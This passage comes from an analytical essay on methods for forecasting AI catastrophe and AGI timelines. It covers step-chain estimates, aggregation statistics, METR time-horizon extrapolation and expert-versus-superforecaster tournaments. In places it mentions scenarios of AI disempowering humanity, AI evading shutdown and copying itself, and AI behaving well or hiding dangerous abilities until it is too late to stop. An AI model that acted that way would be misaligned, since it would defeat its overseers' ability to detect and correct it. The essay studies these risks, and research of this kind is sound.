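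In the first round, about a dozen of the 21 superforecasters gave an overall probability that matches the product of their steps, so those answers provide no separate check. Five gave a higher overall probability, and only one gave a clearly lower one. One forecaster gave an overall estimate of 5%, though their steps multiply to 0.007%, and another gave 15%, though theirs multiply to 0.4%. Those two either thought of routes to catastrophe outside the chain of steps or didn't believe the answer their own steps implied. For most of the group, there is no sign that the chain changed their minds in either direction.

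Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought a forecaster should instead list the many things that must go right for humanity to survive. If six things must go right and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 47%. Soares put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 above 77%. But a list of ways to fail can mislead as easily as a list of stages. Someone who names ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5% chance will get a 40% chance of disaster, and can raise it by adding more routes.

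### Steps at which people could stop the harm

Sceptics can make the opposite complaint about Carlsmith's chain. People who worry about AI wrote it, and they may naturally have listed the steps towards disaster while leaving out the points where someone could intervene. If each of those points were a separate step, the product of the probabilities might be much lower. Carlsmith accepted that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and thought a longer version might be valuable, but he didn't attempt one.

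Carlsmith's report describes how early incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and gives the decline of nuclear power after major accidents as a precedent. It also describes how these responses could fail, for example if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from earlier incidents, or if systems behave well until it is too late to stop them. But Carlsmith included all this in his probabilities for high-impact failures and disempowerment, so a reader can't see how likely he thought each defence was to work.

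Splitting the disempowerment step would make Carlsmith's view easier to examine. Suppose it requires that people fail to notice the problem in time, then fail to shut the systems down, and then never regain control. His 40% implies an average probability of about 74% for each failure, given the ones before, and the superforecasters' 5% implies about 37%. Experts in computer security or emergency response could help estimate the first two, but few people have any basis for judging whether 40% or 5% is right for the whole step.

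Adding steps might lower the estimate simply because people dislike giving high probabilities. Someone who gave each of the three failures 50% would get 12.5%, perhaps without believing that disempowerment was so unlikely. Forecasters could measure this effect by randomly assigning people to a short chain or a long one. If the group with the long chain gave much lower answers, an auditor would know that the number of steps was influencing the result, but not which version was closer to the truth.

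A chain can also leave out an assumption that several of its steps share. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case that AI will seek power needs a strong version of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad finds that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. Carlsmith's chain has no separate step for this thesis, but his probabilities for alignment difficulty and the later steps rely on something like it, so a reader who doubts the thesis would need to lower several of them at once.

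In an earlier review of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty, 0.5% for disempowerment and 0.00002% overall. The overall figure is nearly four million times lower than Soares's. Breaking the risk into steps didn't lead the reviewers to agree, but it showed which claims they disagreed about.

Some newer estimates divide the future into scenarios instead of steps. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for example, gives a 2% chance of mass death if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. To get an overall probability, a forecaster multiplies the risk in each scenario by the chance of that scenario and adds the results. This can't leave out any route to disaster as long as the scenarios cover every possible pace of progress. But the 10% is a single judgment, so readers can't tell from it whether the experts expected safeguards to fail, or which ones.

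### The "Dissolving AI Risk" essay

A health economist who writes as Froolow used a version of Carlsmith's chain to argue that the risk is much lower than most worried people think, with a headline figure of 1.6%. The essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, was an entry in a 2022 contest held by the FTX Future Fund, a charitable funder that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrives.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities where concern about AI is common. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but assumed that AGI would exist, set no deadline, and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Respondents asked directly for the overall probability gave an average of 23.2%, so breaking the risk into steps lowered the estimate only modestly.

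Froolow thought that multiplying averages hid how uncertain people were about each step. To show this uncertainty, Froolow borrowed a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord's study of why we see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Low results are common because one very low answer is enough to produce them. If one step has a probability of 1%, the product can't exceed 1% even if every other step is certain.

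Froolow summarised the 5,000 results with the *geometric mean of odds*. This method converts each probability to odds (20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplies the odds together, takes the 5,000th root, and converts the answer back to a probability. It gives 1.6%, while the ordinary mean of the same results is 9.65%.

A smaller example shows why the two differ so much. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent events, each of which is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 99%. Multiplying the probabilities in each of the four equally likely combinations gives 0.01%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 98.01%. The ordinary mean of these is 25%, but their geometric mean is about 1%, and the geometric mean of odds, which Froolow used, is 2.6%. Among 1,000 such worlds, about 250 would suffer the catastrophe, so 25% is the right probability for someone who doesn't know which world they are in. The risk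 is below 1% in three quarters of these worlds, and nearly all of the 25% comes from the remaining quarter.

The geometric mean of odds also gives inconsistent answers here. It gives 50% for each of the two events alone, which implies a 25% chance of both if they are independent, but it gives 2.6% when applied to both together.

Froolow chose the geometric mean because it is a common way to combine forecasts from different people and gives weight to extreme answers. An ordinary mean treats 99% and 99.99% as nearly the same, although the second leaves one hundredth as much room for doubt. Froolow also considered the summary less important than the spread of results, and later described the preference for the geometric mean as weak.

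Readers replied that Froolow was no longer combining people's forecasts at that stage. The essay described the 5,000 results as possible worlds, and the overall chance of an event is the ordinary mean of its chances in those worlds. One reader pointed out that the essay's own results gave a 7.6% chance of being in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6%. This objection is correct, so nobody should quote 1.6% as the probability of an AI catastrophe, even if they accept every answer in the survey.

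Another reader objected to picking each step's answer from a different person. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about others, and mixing the answers breaks that connection. Suppose one person gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%. Their overall probabilities are 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random reduces the average to 2.6%. Froolow responded by multiplying each respondent's own answers, which gave higher estimates:

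| Summary | Answers mixed across people | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 9.65% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers therefore reduced the ordinary mean by almost half, while the choice of summary statistic changed the result at least sixfold. Neither correction makes the survey a reliable guide to the risk, because the respondents came from communities with unusually strong views about AI.

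Froolow's point about the spread of results is still useful for deciding what to research. A government facing the four worlds in the two-step example would want to know which one it was in, because it would need to act drastically in the dangerous one and do very little in the others. In the survey, Froolow found that it would be most useful to learn whether people could contain an AI that had started to seek power. The self-described experts put the chance of failing to contain it at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about this step, so better evidence on containment would narrow their disagreement more than better evidence on when advanced AI will arrive.

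## Trend extrapolation and timeline models

The first premise in Carlsmith's chain was that powerful AI becomes possible by 2070. Some forecasts of when that will happen come from models that extend a measurable trend until it reaches a chosen threshold.

Several forecasting principles apply to these models. The modeller should fit the trend to the longest series that still reflects how AI develops, because a short series makes it easy to choose a period that suits a preferred conclusion. Anyone projecting further ahead than the data reach back should damp the trend. To test the model out of sample, the modeller could withhold the last two years of data, fit the trend to the rest and compare the projection with the withheld data. Readers also need to know how far the forecast date moves when each assumption changes.

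### Models based on computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that became known as *biological anchors*. Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology. The smallest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the largest is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The largest is about 10^17 times the smallest.
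2. Give each comparison a weight, according to how plausible it seems.
3. Project how much computation a developer could afford each year, given hardware prices, budgets and improvements in algorithms.
4. For each year, add up the weight on the requirements that developers could afford by then. The total is the probability of transformative AI by that year.

The trends in the third step have a long history, at least for hardware prices. Suppose that prices halve every two and a half years, better algorithms halve the computation needed over the same period, and budgets double every two years. Affordable computation then grows about tenfold every two and a half years. If the estimated requirement were wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by less than eight years, but computation would take more than 40 years to grow across the whole range of the six comparisons. The date therefore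 depends largely on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgment.

Saks (2026), in *The Validation Crisis*, gives the 2020 median as about 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and 80% by 2100. Two years later Cotra moved the median to about 2040, with 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The update raised the starting level of hardware about tenfold, put more weight on the smaller requirements and changed the definition of the target. At the growth rates above, the hardware correction accounts for only two or three years, so most of the 12-year shift probably came from the new weights and the new target. Saks objects that Cotra had set no rule in advance for when or how to change either. Updating on new evidence is good practice, but the method didn't determine this update, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether the method works.

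Tom Davidson, who also wrote the report on semi-informative priors, built a model that mainly estimates the length of the *takeoff*, the time between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them. Suppose doing all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) as doing 20%. If effective computation grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. But AI that can do many research tasks also speeds up the design of chips and algorithms. If growth rises to a hundredfold a year after the first two years, the takeoff lasts three years. Davidson's model simulates this feedback continuously, along with the investment that better AI attracts.

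In 2023, Davidson's takeoff model gave about a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, 50% for under three years and 80% for under ten. The model has roughly 70 parameters. Davidson published the results of changing some of them one at a time, which is more than most forecasters do. Saks points out that this misses the effects of changing parameters together, and 70 parameters form 2,415 pairs. The omission matters if the parameters are linked. For instance, if algorithms improve faster than expected partly because hardware does, very short takeoffs are more likely than Davidson estimated. Davidson also took the requirement for full automation largely from Cotra's comparisons, so the two models don't provide independent evidence about when AGI will arrive.

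### METR's time horizon

More recent timeline models start from what AI can already do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an AI model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes 50% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

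A two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's test tasks are tidier than most real work, and it compares the AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows it well. Horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but from very different levels.

Forecasters value the measure because it has risen steadily for years. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The measure also has one of the longest records of any AI benchmark, since METR tested models going back to 2019. But METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and leading models have reached that level. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities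 are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### When AI could do a month-long task

The date at which METR's trend reaches a horizon of one working month depends on which models the trend is fitted to. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubles every 196.5 days based on the whole series, and every 130.8 days based only on models released since 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. That is 747 days at the slower rate and 497 at the faster one.

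The starting point is uncertain too. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. These are the dates at which AI would complete month-long tasks half the time:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Trend since 2019 | Trend since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | October 2028 | November 2027 |
| 12 hours | February 2028 | June 2027 |
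| 66 hours | October 2026 | July 2026 |

Changing the window moves the central date by eight months, and changing the starting horizon within its interval moves it by well over a year. Both dates in the bottom row have already passed, and METR's tasks are too short to show whether AI met them. An even shorter window gives an earlier date. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes recent growth as about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, AI would reach month-long tasks by March 2027.

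The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR replaced its original set with a larger one in January, the doubling time for the whole series barely changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. With the 165-day figure, the central date in the last column would be October 2027 instead of June.

Other checks suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That would move the projected date for a month-long horizon by five months at the faster growth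 rate and eight at the slower one.

Requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast date further. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizon for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If that ratio held, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks 11 to 16 months after reaching 50%.

Real work may require a larger correction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about two to three years. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the gap will keep widening,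 and no fixed delay will correct the forecast.

### Which window is valid?

The principle of using the longest valid series doesn't decide between the two columns, because the dispute is over which data are valid. Epoch AI found that the horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Growth in its own index, which combines many benchmarks, sped up by 90% that April. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If those models changed how AI improves, the older data describe a process that no longer operates. But in a later check, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training hasn't concentrated on that kind of work, so the speed-up may not extend to everything AI does.

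The trend of the leading model can also hide what individual companies are doing. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company took the lead after its speed-up. On this reading, Anthropic made the same one-off improvement later, so forecasters should not expect another doubling of speed every year or two. This is plausible but tentative, because it rests on noisy scores from only two companies.

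A forecast by Cotra provides a small out-of-sample test. In January 2026 the long trend implied a leading horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, up from five for the leading model less than three months earlier. Even at the slower growth rate, the horizon would then reach about 38 hours by the end of December. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. The result only weakly favours the shorter window, because the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is barely above the previous leader's score.

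### The AI 2027 model and the shape of the curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027 and soon surpassing people at everything. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timelines model behind it. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming work of AI research far faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineers.

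In the simplest method, the forecasters start with METR's horizon at 80% success and choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. A computer then repeatedly draws a doubling time and a growth curve at random from ranges the forecasters chose, adds a speed-up for AI's growing help with research, and records when the horizon reaches the target. A second method estimates when AI will master a set of research-engineering tasks, then adds time for the gaps between those tasks and real work. The median dates were 2027 or 2028, depending on the method and on which forecaster set the ranges.

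In some of the simulations each doubling takes as long as the last. In others, which the forecasters called superexponential, each takes 10% less time. Starting from the 12 hours of February 2026 and a first doubling of 130.8 days, the choice has these effects:

| Curve | Month-long tasks | Ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | April 2027 | July 2028 |
| Every doubling takes the same time | June 2027 | December 2029 |
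| Each doubling takes 10% more time | August 2027 | June 2032 |

The choice of curve has little effect on short projections but a large effect on long ones. The last row uses a damped trend, though the damping rule wouldn't require one here, since the series goes back seven years.

The pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized the superexponential curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. In the example above, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029 regardless of how capable AI is at the start, so the forecast date depends mostly on the assumed curve. Starting with a horizon of 12 seconds instead of 12 hours in February 2026 would delay AI's reaching ten-year tasks by only ten months on this curve, compared with more than four years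 on the ordinary exponential.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted METR's past measurements poorly. A graph that the forecasters had circulated showed a different curve from the one in their model. titotal added that several curves with very different futures fit so few data points about equally well.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, including the one about the graph, but defended the idea behind the curve. An AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon must eventually rise faster than an ordinary exponential. Going from one-year to two-year projects may also take fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. This is a good argument that the curve will bend at some point, but it doesn't show that the curve has started to bend or that 10% is the right amount.

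The evidence so far doesn't favour an early upward bend. METR compared curves on data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity in a finite time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that every doubling is equally hard. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling, with no sign that successive doublings get easier for long tasks. The result also suggests that some past growth was easier to achieve because leading models were passing through the two-to-30-minute range. The superexponential line also performed poorly soon after publication. It projected four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, as a commenter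 on tdo's post noted when GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. It models the automation of coding, then of the judgment needed to choose good experiments, and then the resulting acceleration. At its release, it predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mainly because its builders expected less help from AI before that point. By November 2026, the group again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simplified version with eight parameters, which METR's *Notes* summarises. In February 2026, this version predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. The 2027 and 2032 predictions are for different events and were made in different months, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much of the difference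 comes from the extra parameters. Running both models on the same data to predict the same event would isolate that effect.

### An audit with tools from finance

Saks, an engineer who builds automated trading systems, argues that timeline forecasters make a mistake that ruins traders. Someone who tests 200 worthless strategies on the same past prices can expect the best one to come out about 2.7 standard errors above zero by luck alone. A trader who reports only that strategy will look skilled until it is used on new prices. Investors therefore use the *deflated Sharpe ratio* to test whether a strategy's average return, relative to its variability, is higher than luck would produce after that many tries.

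Saks adapted this into a method for widening a forecast's uncertainty interval, and applied it to forecasts by Cotra, Davidson, METR, Grace and colleagues, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast added up three trends. Computing power and algorithms would each improve by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) a year, and better ways of using the models would add one or two orders in total. Together these came to about five orders of magnitude between 2023 and 2027, which Aschenbrenner argued was enough to reach the level of an AI researcher. Saks objects that Aschenbrenner estimated the rates from the years 2019 to 2023 and extended them without setting aside any period to test them.

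Before doing the calculation, Saks predicted that the method would make Aschenbrenner's interval at least 2.3 times wider. The calculated factor was 1.285, which would widen a ten-year interval to about 13 years. Saks reported the failed prediction prominently and attributed it to an overconfident guess rather than to the method.

That may be so, but the assumptions behind the correction fit AI badly, as Saks partly acknowledges:

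- The correction treats returns as independent draws from a process that doesn't change. AI developers build each model on the last, and the pace of progress has changed at least once. Twenty-six models therefore contain much less information than 26 separate observations.
- A trader can count the strategies a computer has tried. Forecasters rarely record how many versions of a model they considered, and the correction depends on that count. The best of ten worthless strategies lands about 1.5 standard errors above zero, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.
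- A strategy has profits to score. A forecast of AGI has no equivalent before AGI arrives, so Saks had to construct a substitute.

Saks also treats the many parameters in Davidson's model as a sign of exposure to this kind of luck. The comparison to trading is weak because traders keep whichever settings earned the most, whereas Davidson set many parameters from outside evidence and had no past takeoff to fit them to. Having many parameters creates uncertainty, but testing different combinations of their values would measure it more directly than correcting for lucky searches.

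Neither 2.3 nor 1.285 therefore shows how wide the interval should be. Testing whether the widened intervals are better would require checking how often they contain the actual outcome. Saks's more useful proposal is to reconstruct a forecast as it stood on its publication date, using only information available then, and score it against what has happened since. This works for intermediate quantities such as computing power and time horizons even though AGI hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that outsiders challenge the core assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with outcomes, as happens in climate modelling.

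### A trend that broke upwards

Extrapolating AI trends can underestimate progress, although Saks's criticism might leave the impression that it mainly overestimates it. OpenAI's recent data are an example. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the *loss* measures how badly the model predicts. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Anyone who had followed the usual advice to fit the longest series and then damp the trend would have badly underestimated the improvement.

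Whether the new slope will continue depends on what caused the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent slope partly reflects catching up. Averaged over the whole period from late 2022, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate but a third of the new one. If AI systems are now speeding up the research itself, the new slope could persist or steepen. Part of the change might come from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's sample was small and that the company changed how its models divide text into pieces, but doubts that this explains the shape of the trend.

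A break in the loss trend doesn't necessarily mean AGI will arrive sooner. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss hardly changed, while its models became far more capable. The opposite may now be happening, since Epoch AI's index and another capability index, the MCI, don't show the break that appears in the loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss doesn't measure.

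The new slope is based on about nine months of data. Under the damping rule, a modeller could project it unchanged until roughly August 2027, and at a reduced rate after that.

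## How several forecasts are combined

Forecasters who start from different past cases, steps or trends reach different estimates, so the organisers of surveys and tournaments usually combine many answers into one. This is harder for AI risk than for most subjects, because the answers can differ by a factor of hundreds and the forecasters often know one another.

### Why averaging works and what limits it

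Suppose 25 people guess the year in which AI will reach some level of capability, and each guess is typically ten years off. If their errors are independent, some will guess too early and others too late, so much of the error will cancel out when the guesses are averaged. Averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of people, which here reduces it to two years.

People who have read the same books and talked to one another tend to err in the same direction, and those errors don't cancel. Let σ be one person's typical error, *n* the number of people, and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The typical error of the average is then

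σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If ρ is 0.5, averaging 25 people's forecasts leaves a typical error of 7.2 years rather than two. Asking 2,500 people only reduces it to 7.1, because a larger group shrinks the second term but not the first. The average of ten people whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 would have a typical error of 4.4 years. An organiser who already has many similar people should therefore look for people who are likely to make different errors.

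Nobody can calculate ρ for P(doom), since there are no outcomes to measure the errors against. An auditor can only look at how the organisers recruited the group and what its members had in common.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other threats to humanity. They answered 59 questions. They forecast alone at first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's work.

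The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so for the long-range questions they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts. The idea is that if the others are thinking carefully, the best way to predict their answers is to think carefully too. Participants could also win prizes for written reasoning that helped others forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that those who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk. This is only weak evidence for the lower estimates, because reciprocal scoring also rewards people for predicting the group's mistakes.

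The median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. In percentage points, the two groups differed more about AI than about any other risk. But the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction from AI, and more than seven times for extinction from nuclear war (0.55% and 0.074%). Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how people judge danger or use small probabilities in general, rather than what they know about AI.

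Few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Several later blamed the format, because replies in the comment threads could take more than a week and participants had to spread their attention over too many questions. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

### The adversarial collaboration

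In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. The organisers chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned experts whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned expert spent 31.

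Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median was initially 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, the 250-fold difference that Lohn cites. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected.

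Each group could summarise most of the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, that killing people in remote places is hard, and that theories about AI's goals lack real examples. The concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, that nobody knows how to align a very capable AI, and that competition would make developers careless. The same dispute over how to list the steps came up in the reviews of Carlsmith's report.

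The two groups agreed about much else. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the median concerned forecaster gave 88%. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable within a thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this in 2045 and the sceptics in 2450. Many of the sceptics apparently doubted that the danger would come soon more than they doubted that it existed.

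Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates. These are the median answers for some of them:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
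| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or a similarly famous one in mathematics | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% |

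Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts at all if the alignment researchers became less worried, so the answer to that question would probably widen the gap between the groups.

The first question in the table did most to bring the groups together, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, who were 22.7 points apart. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining the two people's odds gives a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, or about 95% of the original gap.

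Some of this is a matter of logic. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of raising it above 1%, because that chance alone would imply a current estimate above 0.1%. But participants also disagreed about what the evidence would mean. One concerned participant would lower their estimate from 60% to 3% if evaluators found the abilities, reasoning that a dangerous AI clever enough to have them would probably hide them.

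Surprisingly fast progress in AI might not settle the dispute either. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve one of the famous mathematics problems by 2030, but said a solution would hardly change their estimates of the risk.

### Which average to use

Any single estimate for the two groups depends heavily on the averaging rule. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of odds, the rule Froolow used, is about 1.7%. The results also differ when each rule combines all 22 final forecasts:

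| Rule | The two group medians | All 22 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Median | 10.1% | 2.2% |

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the two groups is right but doesn't know which. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the overall probability is half of 20% plus half of 0.12%, or about 10%. With unequal weights, someone who gave the concerned group only a 10% chance of being right would still get 2.1%, nearly 18 times the sceptics' estimate. The main objection is that the sceptics' 0.12% may already allow for the possibility that the other group is right, in which case averaging counts it twice.

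Rosenberg and colleagues combine two people's views about a crux using the geometric mean of odds, because they think of probabilities as more multiplicative than additive. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles a risk, but barely changes its arithmetic mean with another person's 20%. The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. Suppose both groups see evidence that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The geometric mean of odds is then 8% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 28% if the groups update first and 36% if they update afterwards. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence should also shift weight towards the concerned group, which found it less surprising. With that correction, the arithmetic mean gives 36% in either order.

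Very low answers can dominate a geometric mean. Two sceptics gave final forecasts of one in a million. If they had said one in 10,000, the combined figure for all 22 people would have been 1.8% rather than 1.2%. Few people can tell those two probabilities apart by introspection, and one of the two sceptics had mistyped their first forecast.

A median protects against typing errors and extreme answers, but it works badly when answers fall into two clusters. The 2.2% median in the table is halfway between the highest estimate among the sceptics, 2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants, 2.4%. Three more people with estimates of 9% or above would have raised the median to 9%.

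None of these numbers should be presented as "the experts' estimate", because the organisers recruited equal numbers of participants from opposite ends of the debate, and any average reflects that choice. The arithmetic mean falls between 5% and 15%, but only two of the 22 participants gave final forecasts in that range. Publishing each group's median is more informative and lets readers choose the weights. A government comparing the costs and benefits of a policy may still need one number, but it can state the weights it used.

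Some decisions can be made without a combined forecast. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, even though their estimates of the chance of extinction differed eightfold. One sceptic in the later project thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

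### Who is in the pool

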